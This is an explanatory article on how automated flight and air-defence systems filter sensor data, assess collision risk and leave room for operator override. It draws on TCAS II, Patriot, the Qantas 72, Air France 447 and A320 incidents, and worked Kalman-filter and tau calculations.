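# Automating Cognitive Tasks in Flight and Targeting Systems: Filtering, Alerts, Options and Operator Override

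## What are the stages of an automated task, and what does it mean to override one?

Aircraft and weapon systems carry software that does mental work people once did, such as sorting sensor data, predicting where an object is going, rating the danger, and proposing or starting a response. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation as any device or system that takes over, partly or fully, a function that a human operator used to perform. Many such systems still have an operator (a pilot, an air traffic controller, a missile crew) whose job includes catching the machine's errors. An override is any act by which that operator sets aside what the system has filtered, concluded, proposed or started. It may require only a glance at a second instrument, or it may require stopping a missile in flight.

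### An encounter in the air and an engagement from the ground

Suppose two airliners are flying level at 8,000 feet, straight towards each other, closing at 480 knots. Both carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which works independently of ground-based air traffic control. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet explains the logic of version 7.1, under which the encounter runs roughly like this.

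About once a second, each TCAS unit sends out a radio interrogation and the transponder on the other aircraft replies. The software discards ground reflections and replies to other interrogators, then tracks the other aircraft's range, bearing and altitude. It divides range by closing speed to get an approximate time to the closest point of approach. At a closing speed of 480 knots, the gap shrinks by eight nautical miles a minute, so at 5.3 miles the crews have 40 seconds left. That is the threshold in this height band for a traffic advisory, an alert that helps the crew find the intruder by eye and prepares them for a possible avoidance instruction. At 3.3 miles, with 25 seconds left, the software declares a threat. It models a climb and a descent, picks a direction, and coordinates with the other aircraft over a data link so that the two crews get opposite instructions. Each crew then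 receives a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot how to climb, descend or level off to avoid a collision.

The computer does nothing more to the flight path, so a pilot has to fly the climb. The logic assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds, pulls a quarter g and climbs at 1,500 feet a minute. With that response, the climbing aircraft gains about 460 feet before the two pass, which is more than the target separation of 350 feet at this height.

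Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, goes through similar steps, but the outcome can be very different. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who has been associated with the system for more than 35 years, describes how the radar detects and classifies an object while people add any outside context they have. The next step is to determine whether the object is hostile and a valid target. According to a US Army field manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software evaluates the tracks for this purpose and also works out the order in which to engage them. Firing then depends on which mode the system is switched to. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

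### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages. Information acquisition is the sensing and filtering of data. Information analysis turns the data into predictions and assessments. Decision and action selection chooses a response, and action implementation carries it out. The stage of automation is the part of the task the machine does, and the level of automation is how much of that part it does, from none of it to all of it without informing anyone.

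A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. TCAS II does nearly all the acquisition and analysis, narrows the selection to a single instruction, and leaves the implementation to the pilot. Patriot has separate settings for identification (automatic or manual) and engagement (automatic or semi-automatic), so a crew can automate one without fully automating the other.

The ten-level scale of automation is older than the stages. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, and people have since applied it to aircraft, trains, cars and power stations. The scale runs from level 1, where the person gets no assistance, to level 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the person. The middle levels matter most for overriding because the operator can still choose,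 approve or stop something. The wording below follows the National Research Council's printed version; the examples at levels 2, 3 and 7 are generic.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A controller's display marks every altitude free of conflicting traffic |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A planning tool shortlists three launchers for one incoming track |
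| 4 | Suggests one option | TCAS II instructs a climb, which the pilot flies by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Patriot in automatic mode |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | An automatic throttle adds full power near a stall, then lights a caption |

At levels 8 and 9 the computer acts and informs the person only on request, or only when its own program calls for it.

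At level 5, management by consent, the system acts only after an operator approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless an operator stops it. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("levels of automation"), adds a level 6.5 to fill what he and his colleagues identified as an important gap between levels 6 and 7. At level 6.5, the machine announces an action and carries it out at once, so the operator knows what is happening but has no time to object. Level 7 doesn't guarantee even this advance notice.

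In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they cited most was control. They moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when task criticality was low. Of those surveyed, 78.2% also reported that automation had surprised them at some point. Stated preferences don't show which arrangement produces fewer accidents. They are also hard to apply to air defence, where time pressure and criticality are both high, because the first favours management by exception and the second favours management by consent.

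For air traffic control tasks with much uncertainty and risk, a National Research Council panel recommended automating the decision no further than level 4, at which the system suggests a preferred option. The panel also wanted the operator to carry out the suggestion by hand or voice, because the physical act encourages the operator to review it.

### What an operator does to override

At the acquisition stage, overriding means bypassing the filter to check raw data or another sensor. A pilot looks out of the window, or a missile crew asks a neighbouring unit what its radar shows. The National Research Council distinguishes a filter that greys out less relevant items from one that removes them from the display. An operator can still inspect a greyed-out aircraft, but needs some independent reason to suspect that a removed one is missing.

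Overriding an analysis means discounting the system's assessment while accepting the data behind it. For example, an operator may accept that the radar has found a real object but doubt the label "missile" because of the object's speed. Hawley reports that after two fatal errors in 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot trainees how to query the system to confirm or disconfirm its classification of a track.

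Once the machine is selecting an action, the operator can choose something outside the list or refuse consent. Either choice can affect safety. If one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend, a pilot who stays level instead of climbing still has whatever separation the other aircraft's descent provides, but a pilot who descends may cancel it. The FAA notes that pilots manoeuvred opposite to the displayed advisory in a near-collision over Japan in 2001 and in the collision at Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

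Once implementation has begun, the operator can only veto the action, abort it or take over manually. Operators can also override a stage in advance by switching it off. For example, TCAS II has a setting that keeps traffic advisories but suppresses resolution advisories, and the system does the same automatically below about 1,000 feet above the ground.

### When an override is usable

A control labelled "stop" is worth having only if a person can use it in time. The operator has to get through four things before the effect becomes irreversible:

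time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time left

For a system that acts by itself, the time left is the veto window, which runs from when an operator can first learn of an automatic action to the last moment anyone can stop it. Its length varies enormously between systems. The National Research Council says that the important safety consequences of an automation failure all relate to how far the available time exceeds the recovery response time. Its panel also warns that a model built on median response times can have very different implications from one built on the slowest, and that it is in rare emergencies that slow responses cause harm.

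In the example of the two airliners, the climbing pilot must start within about nine seconds of the advisory to reach the full 350 feet if the other aircraft does nothing. Starting after 15 seconds yields roughly 210 feet. The pilot therefore has about nine seconds to check the advisory against the traffic display, the view outside and the controller's last instruction. After that, the pilot can no longer comply in full, even if it was reasonable to doubt the advisory.

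To override an automated system, an operator needs enough time and also needs to know that the system is acting and why. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of MCAS, the automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. The user manual did not describe MCAS, and pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override.

A person who sees the error may still lack the authority to intervene, or may expect punishment for doing so. Flight crews are permitted to override a resolution advisory, but according to guidance reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to one "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

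Finally, the operator needs a control that does what they believe it does. Hawley describes a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which this was missing. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, commanders had crews put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F-18.

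An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The abort control existed and the director had authority to use it, but the board and Hawley differ on whether he could have understood the situation in time to act. The field manual's assurance that an operator can override any automatic engagement decision covers only the existence of the control, not the other conditions above.

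### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Hawley argues, for example, that the Army's confidence in Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake.

An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft without an operating transponder, so a crew that watches only the traffic display will not turn away from one. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, as when a Patriot crew fired in self-defence at the Tornado after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes on radars). Hawley sees the crews as doing what the Army had trained them to do, rather than as careless.

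Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, a pilot might stay level despite a correct instruction to climb, after many needless alerts. Real cases are harder to classify. The FAA reports that pilots did not follow a majority of the initial advisories that reversed their aircraft's vertical direction, such as an instruction to climb during a descent, and that controllers found the ones pilots did follow disruptive. The designers then changed the logic to issue fewer of these reversals. The refusals count as aversion only where following the advisory would have been better, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show how often that was true.

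Both faults are more likely when an operator lacks situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. The tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready lacked part of it, because he either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in. How much situation awareness an operator keeps depends partly on which stage the machine has taken over.

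### The case against level scales

Shneiderman objects that the ten levels of automation lie on a single line from human control to computer automation. Designers who think this way believe that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman proposes separate axes for control and automation, so that a system can score high on both. His example is the surgical robot, which automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control over the incision than a bare hand would.

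Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues had already criticized the single scale of automation in 2013, as one of several "myths" about autonomous systems. Johnson and colleagues later argued for designing systems in which people and machines work as partners. Shneiderman also dislikes the scale, but he rejects the idea of partnership. He thinks computers are not teammates, and that such language blurs who is responsible.

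A single rating such as "Level 6" does not show whether the operator can see the raw radar picture, question a classification or pick a different target. The four-stage model partly solves this by rating each stage separately, which also lets a designer automate the analysis heavily while leaving the choice to a person. The National Research Council had taken a similar approach two years earlier with three scales, and it cautioned that the levels were qualitative and not a true ordinal measure.

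But each stage is still rated on a single scale from manual to automatic, which can hide differences in how much control operators have. Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode is that it has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. A redesigned Patriot with many such points would still be at level 6, but its crew would have far more control.

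Shneiderman goes too far when he says the stages still imply that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues made the consequences for human performance their primary test of a design, and the 1998 panel told designers to go no higher than level 4 when the risk is high. Shneiderman's own diagram, which puts automation and human control on separate axes, still shows a trade-off between them where it matters most. He places defensive weapons alongside airbags and pacemakers, in the region of high automation and low human control, because those applications leave no time for a person to intervene. Separating the two axes helps a designer only when the operator has seconds or minutes to act.

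A more damaging objection comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who report, from twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, that human factors models have been of little use in predicting how well people and automation perform together. Because the studies covered process control, the finding may not fully apply to cockpits. But the history of the Patriot missile system supports it, because the crew changes the effective level of automation as much as the switch does. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

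## How does a system filter noise, and what can the operator no longer see?

Sensor readings are never exactly right. Altitude readings can jump by tens of feet from one second to the next even when an aircraft is flying level. Some faults produce spikes, brief readings far from the true value. Radar also picks up clutter (unwanted echoes from hills, waves, rain and birds). It registers false returns from empty sky whenever random noise in the receiver exceeds the detection threshold.

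Sensors produce so much data that even very rare errors add up. Suppose a radar checks a million cells of sky on each sweep, and each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of a false return. The radar will average one false return per sweep, or 360 an hour if it sweeps every ten seconds. A controller could not work with all of them on the screen, and an autopilot that reacted to every error in its altitude readings would never hold the aircraft steady.

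Software therefore cleans the data at the acquisition stage, before it predicts anything or raises an alert. The operator usually sees only the result.

### The Kalman filter

Many tracking and navigation systems use some form of the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. It expresses uncertainty as a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

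For example, an aircraft is cruising at about 10,000 feet and produces one altitude reading per second. The random error in a reading has a standard deviation of 40 feet, so its variance is 1,600. The filter's current estimate is 10,000 feet, with a variance of 320 (a standard deviation of about 18 feet). The next reading is 10,050 feet, and the filter processes it in four steps.

1. Predict. The filter assumes level flight, so it expects 10,000 feet again. Because the aircraft may have drifted during that second, it adds 80 to the variance, which gives 400.
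2. Compare. The reading minus the prediction is 10,050 − 10,000 = 50 feet.
3. Weight. The weight on the new reading, known as the Kalman gain, is the prediction's variance divided by the total: 400 / (400 + 1,600) = 0.2.
4. Update. The new estimate is 10,000 + 0.2 × 50 = 10,010 feet, and its variance is (1 − 0.2) × 400 = 320.

The variance returns to its starting value, so the weight stays at 0.2 for later readings. If the next reading is 9,970 feet, the estimate moves from 10,010 to 10,002 feet. The displayed altitude falls by only 8 feet when the raw readings fall by 80 feet in one second.

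The 80 in the first step is the designer's guess about how much the aircraft is likely to move on its own. A larger number makes the filter follow new readings more closely. This choice affects everything the operator sees afterwards, but the display doesn't show it.

### Gating and voting

A weight of 0.2 softens an ordinary error, but a big spike would still do damage. A false reading of 10,900 feet would drag the estimate up by 180 feet. Designers therefore add a gate, which discards any measurement too far from the prediction. A common choice is three standard deviations of the expected difference:

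discard if |reading − prediction| > 3 × √(400 + 1,600) ≈ 134 feet

The spike clearly fails this test. About one good reading in 370 also fails, if the errors follow a normal distribution. At one reading a second, the filter therefore discards a valid measurement roughly every six minutes, which does little harm as long as the next reading passes.

A system with redundant sensors can also compare their readings. If three airspeed sensors give 270, 272 and 90 knots, the average is about 211 knots, which is far too low. The median is 270, and it would still be 270 if the faulty sensor gave zero. Taking the median is a simple form of voting, since any two sensors that agree outvote the third.

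Voting needs at least three sensors. With two, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong, and with one it can't even detect a disagreement. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX originally acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The sensors also have to fail independently. If the same cause makes two of the three wrong in the same way, they outvote the correct one.

### What smoothing costs

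The filter in the example assumes level flight. If the aircraft starts to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, the estimate falls behind because each reading moves it only part of the way toward the measured value. A smaller weight removes more noise but increases this lag.

| Weight on each new reading | Random error left in level flight (standard deviation) | Eventual lag in the climb | Time until the estimate has risen 100 feet |
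|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 feet | 25 feet | 5 seconds |
| 0.2 | 13 feet | 100 feet | 8 seconds |
| 0.1 | 9 feet | 225 feet | 10 seconds |

The aircraft gains 100 feet in four seconds. A few seconds of extra delay matter in collision avoidance, where a traffic advisory may come only 40 seconds before closest approach.

The gate can make the estimate lag further behind. With a weight of 0.2, readings in the climb eventually arrive about 125 feet above the prediction, just inside the 134-foot limit, and random error pushes roughly four in ten of them outside it. Each time the filter discards a reading, the estimate falls another 25 feet behind, so the next reading is even more likely to be discarded. Unless the design accounts for this, the filter will keep showing level flight while the aircraft climbs.

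Most real trackers also estimate vertical speed, which removes the lag in a steady climb, though not when the climb begins or ends. Some run one model for steady flight and another for manoeuvres, and give more weight to whichever better fits recent readings. But any filter that discards readings needs a rule for when to start accepting them again, and the Airbus A330's rule had a gap.

### Qantas Flight 72

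On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the cause to how the flight control computers filtered one measurement.

That measurement was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the computers push the nose down when the angle passes a limit. Three air data units send the computers this angle, along with airspeed, altitude and other data.

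For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values. They treated angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be wrong even if the left sensor was correct. The designers therefore had the computers use the average of sensors 1 and 2 to fly the aircraft, and use all three only to check for errors.

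The computers compared the values 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of the current ones. If any sensor differed too much for more than a second, they rejected the air data from that sensor's unit for the rest of the flight. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it against the median or applying the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

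These rules handled a single short spike, which was over before the hold ended, and a permanently failed sensor, which the computers had rejected by then. But if one spike started the hold and vanished within a second, and another was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted the second spike as real.

Air data unit 1 produced that pattern. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26. (Above 30 degrees, they would have switched to a reduced mode that lacks one of their two nose-down corrections.) Airbus simulations showed that the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold. The limit on the rate of change, which was meant to prevent such errors, then came back into force and prolonged this one by letting the false value fall only gradually. Both corrections stayed active for about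 1.8 seconds, one commanding four degrees of nose-down elevator and the other six.

The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The ATSB found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

The crew had noticed something wrong two minutes before the first one. The autopilot disconnected, stall and overspeed warnings sounded briefly and repeatedly, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated. The first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by those. This was a good override at the acquisition stage, because he found an independent source and stopped relying on the faulty one.

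But the computers kept using air data unit 1. A message reported a fault in the unit's inertial section, which measures attitude, but none reported a fault in its air data, and no message before the first pitch-down indicated a problem with the flight controls. When the nose dropped, the captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick. This had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and 2.8 seconds in the second. The aircraft then responded normally, and he recovered the height and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

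Switching off the faulty unit would have ended the spikes, since the ATSB found that the abnormal behaviour continued until someone shut it down. After the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for crews and redesigned the filter. A clearer message during the flight might have led the crew to switch the unit off. But by the second pitch-down, they had alarms they could not silence and more messages scrolling past than they could work through, so they could easily have missed another one.

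The filter was generally effective. It blocked almost all the spikes on this flight. It had also worked in 2006, when the same unit on the same aircraft apparently produced false readings for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. The ATSB found only one such accident in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The designers had rewritten this part of the software after a problem in flight tests but had not considered repeated spikes. According to the ATSB, a systematic check of the transitions between the filter's modes would probably have exposed this weakness.

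The design also hid successful filtering from the crew. When the computers rejected a unit's air data for the rest of a flight, they displayed no warning or caution. The crew would then have no reason to suspect that they were flying with two trusted units instead of three, and no way to settle a later disagreement between the two.

### Air France 447

Less than eight months later, another A330 received bad air data, but this time the computers rejected it and returned control to the pilots.

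Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the sequence began when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes that measure airspeed, making the measured speeds inconsistent. The flight control system then worked as designed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, it rejected the air data, disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle, and moved to a control mode with fewer protections.

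Ice can affect several probes at once, so the readings were not independent, and a better voting rule would not have supplied a reliable airspeed. The A330's angle-of-attack filter had a similar weakness in theory, since two sensors failing together could have caused it to reject the correct one. Airbus had identified this case during development and, as the ATSB reports, considered a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable". That may be a fair estimate for separate electronic faults, but it is of little use for judging the risk of failures caused by weather.

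The handover was abrupt, but when an A330's autopilot disconnects by itself, a distinctive alarm sounds and a message appears. The pilots therefore had notice that the autopilot was off, but they still had to work out why and what they could trust instead. According to the BEA, one of the steps that led to the accident was that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it.

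The aircraft's pitch and engine thrust did provide an independent source. A pilot who knows both can hold a safe speed without an airspeed indicator, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on this. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the procedure, and neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The captain was on a rest break. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the copilots' control inputs had taken the aircraft outside the conditions it was built to fly in. All 228 people on board died.

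Rejecting doubtful data sooner improves safety only if the crew can cope with the result, because each rejection may hand them a difficult task with no preparation. Qantas 72 alone would favor earlier rejection, but Air France 447 shows this risk. The Qantas captain had two steady displays for comparison and was flying by hand before the trouble peaked, while the Air France copilots had inconsistent speeds and no relevant training.

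### The Airbus A320 recall

Both of those accidents began with false data from outside the flight control computers, whereas the November 2025 recall concerned data that may have gone wrong inside one.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a blog copy of the preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the height loss as about 100 feet. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the path by itself. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

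Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, which The Air Current quoted, identified a weakness in the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll, when one version of the hardware ran software called L104. The corruption Airbus described is a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

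The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was more cautious about the cause than the headlines were. The reason it gave for its emergency airworthiness directive, reproduced in FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), does not mention corrupted data or radiation. EASA wrote that Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor", and warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for a few ferry flights without passengers. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, kept the same account of the cause.

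Other bodies have put it more strongly. A regional working paper from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) calls the weakness to radiation the "specific root cause", but it takes its explanation from Airbus's alert, so it is not independent confirmation. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, in *Single Event Upset*, considers a particle strike the most likely trigger and puts the recall at about 6,000 aircraft.

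Investigators have established much less. The NTSB's preliminary report mentions a concern with the ELAC's software design, which it attributes to Airbus and calls a possible contributing factor. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice from the French bureau BEA, adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another. If this is right, the error got through during a changeover, as it did on Qantas 72. However, the notice relies on preliminary US data, and the NTSB investigation was still open in May 2026.

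Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains why a software update could matter for a hardware fault. Airliners are protected mainly by having several channels do the same calculation and vote, so that one corrupted channel is outvoted. Software can add further protection. On the Airbus A380's landing gear system, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, so the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, but says this is a guess.

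A pilot could have done little about such an error, because the autopilot corrected it within seconds and crews have no display of the values inside an ELAC. Airlines and regulators had to fix the problem, and the fix was cheap where a software change was enough. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the US register might need the work, at three hours of labour each.

### Radar tracks and image detections that never appear

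An operator can examine a false item on the screen and reject it, but cannot examine an item that the filter has deleted. To check the filter, the operator needs another source that does not share its errors. A second program that analyses the same blurred image will tend to miss the same things.

Radar shows how easily this happens. Lowering the detection threshold reveals weaker targets and lets in more noise. In a standard textbook model of a target whose echo fluctuates, the chance of detecting it on one sweep is

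detection probability = (false-return probability)^(1 / (1 + S))

where S is the average strength of the echo relative to the noise. Take the radar with a million cells and a one-in-a-million chance of a false return in each. A target with an S of 20 appears on 52% of sweeps. Relaxing the false-return probability to one in 10,000 raises this to 65%, but the number of phantoms goes from one per sweep to 100.

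Designers usually keep the strict threshold and add a further filter. For example, the tracker may display an object only after detecting it on at least three of five sweeps. Noise rarely passes this test, and the target with an S of 20 passes it slightly more than half the time in any given set of five. A small drone with an S of 5, which the radar detects on 10% of sweeps, passes less than 1% of the time. The operator's display therefore usually shows nothing there, even though the drone has returned some echoes. Many radars also discard slow-moving returns to remove ground clutter, which can hide a hovering helicopter.

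A filter can also show positions that no sensor has measured. When a radar loses an object for a few sweeps, the tracker often continues the track along its predicted path. Unless the display marks these positions as estimates, the operator can't distinguish them from measured ones.

Image-recognition software, such as that in the Pentagon's Project Maven, applies the same kind of threshold. The software gives each possible object a confidence score and displays those above a set value. Two measures describe the result:

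precision = correct detections / all detections shown

recall = correct detections / all real objects present

Low precision means many false boxes on the screen, and low recall means many objects are left unmarked. The invented figures below show how changing the threshold raises one measure and lowers the other in a set of images containing 100 vehicles.

| Confidence threshold | Boxes shown | Correct | Precision | Recall | Vehicles not shown |
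|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 98 | 25% | 98% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 90 | 75% | 90% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 60 | 95% | 60% | 40 |

An operator working at the highest threshold would check 63 boxes and find three mistakes, so the software would seem excellent. The screen would not show that 40 vehicles were missing. The operator can estimate precision from the boxes, but measuring recall requires searching the original images, and the more precise the software is, the less reason anyone has to do that.

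Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would recover nearly all the vehicles but would also produce 302 false boxes. A display could instead grey out the doubtful detections, but someone would still need time to check them. In targeting, the missing objects may also be people. An operator who checks an area for bystanders by looking for boxes labelled "person" will count only those whom the software detected with enough confidence.

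## How does a system compute trajectories and the risk of an encounter?

After filtering, the computer has a track for each object, which is an estimate of its position and velocity. The analysis stage projects these tracks forward to determine whether two objects will come too close, and how soon. Most methods start with the simplifying assumption that every object keeps moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

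### The closest point of approach

Treat one aircraft as standing still. Let s be the other aircraft's position relative to it, and v the other aircraft's relative velocity. After a time t the relative position is s + tv, so the square of the distance between them is

r² = s² + 2t(s·v) + t²v²

Here s·v is the dot product: multiply the two east-west parts, multiply the two north-south parts, and add the results. Plotted against time, r² is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point comes where the slope, 2(s·v) + 2tv², equals zero, and this gives the time to the closest point of approach:

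t = −(s·v) / v²

Putting that t back into s + tv gives the miss distance. If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart.

Suppose two turboprop airliners are flying at 22,000 feet on opposite headings, each at 300 knots. One is 6 nautical miles ahead of the other and 2 miles to its right, so s = (6, 2) and v = (−600, 0). Then s·v is −3,600, v² is 360,000, and t is 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. By then the 6-mile gap has closed, and the airliners pass 2 miles apart.

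Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues derive the formula this way for unmanned aircraft in *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models*. Ground systems now use it too. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes a planning tool for air traffic controllers that applies the formula to straight segments of a path and reports a conflict if the predicted separation is under 5 nautical miles. The two turboprops, which would miss each other by 2 miles, are in conflict by that standard, although an onboard collision-avoidance system would not need to act.

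### Tau and modified tau

The formula requires the other aircraft's bearing, or direction, which TCAS measures poorly. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that TCAS calculates range from the time a radio reply takes, but must estimate bearing from small differences in the signal, with errors that persist from one reading to the next. TCAS therefore relies mainly on tau, which is range divided by closing speed and does not require bearing.

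Tau equals the true time to the closest point only when the aircraft are heading straight at each other. For the two turboprops, the range is 6.3 miles and the closing speed is 569 knots, so tau is 40 seconds, while the true time is 36 seconds. Thirty seconds later, the true time is 6 seconds, but tau is still 30 seconds. At the closest point, the closing speed is zero, so tau is infinite.

Slow encounters expose a more dangerous flaw. An aircraft that drifts closer at a few knots can come very near while tau remains large. TCAS II therefore uses a modified version:

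modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

D is a protective distance that depends on altitude. For resolution advisories between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the FAA booklet gives D as 1.1 nautical miles. Two encounters in that altitude range show how much difference D makes.

| Encounter | Range | Closing speed | Tau | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 6 nautical miles | 600 knots | 36 seconds | 34.8 seconds |
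| Overtaking | 1.5 nautical miles | 60 knots | 90 seconds | 41.6 seconds |

For the head-on pair, the calculation is (36 − 1.21) / (6 × 600) = 0.00966 hours, or 34.8 seconds. The threshold for a resolution advisory in this band is 35 seconds, so the pair has just crossed it. With simple tau, it would have crossed only one second later.

The overtaking pair is still above the threshold but will cross it in about four seconds, at a range of 1.43 miles. Simple tau would not have reached 35 seconds until the aircraft were 0.58 miles apart. The crew has already received a traffic advisory, because that alert uses a longer threshold of 48 seconds and a larger D of 1.3 miles.

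Modified tau still does not account for how far to the side an aircraft will pass. For the two turboprops with the 2-mile offset, it would fall below 35 seconds even though they are in no danger. TCAS version 7.0 added a filter that uses range and bearing to suppress advisories against aircraft that will pass well to one side.

The D in the formula is based on a guess about what the other pilot might do. Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, explains that it protects against an intruder accelerating towards you at a third of a g. Modified tau therefore estimates the earliest time a collision could occur, while simple tau estimates when one would occur if the closing speed stayed the same. TCAS projects the vertical separation at both times and uses the smaller figure. If the aircraft would swap altitudes between those times, it sets the separation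 to zero.

The formula only roughly approximates that acceleration. Kuchar reports that at low closing speeds it can underestimate the time to collision by more than 20 seconds, compared with an exact solution. TCAS may then project that two aircraft will cross in altitude when one will be clearly above the other, and it may direct the pilot to maneuver in the wrong direction.

The obvious fix was to use the exact formula, which Kuchar tested in simulation with 200,000 encounters for each combination of formula, equipment and pilot response in each of five altitude layers. The exact formula removed most of the bad outcomes in slow, high-altitude encounters. But against intruders without TCAS it slightly raised the overall risk, and it produced about 10% more advisories that took one aircraft through the other's altitude. Kuchar concluded that the results did not support the change. Engineers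 had worried since 1998 that a new formula would interact badly with the rest of the logic. Nobody had found a case in real operations where the old formula had caused a problem, although Kuchar warned that such cases can go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

### The vertical test and the choice of manoeuvre

A resolution advisory also requires the intruder to pass a vertical test. Vertical tau is the altitude difference divided by the vertical closing speed, and its threshold in this band is again 35 seconds. An intruder also passes if it is within 700 feet vertically, whatever its vertical speed.

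The head-on pair is at the same altitude, so it meets the vertical test immediately and both crews get an advisory. If one aircraft were cruising level 1,000 feet above the other, neither crew would get an advisory, because the gap would be above the 700-foot threshold and not closing. If the higher aircraft were descending at 2,000 feet a minute, vertical tau would be 30 seconds and both crews would get the advisory.

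TCAS then picks the direction, up or down, that gives more vertical separation, but prefers one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. It chooses the weakest instruction in that direction that achieves the target separation, which is 600 feet at this height. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb".

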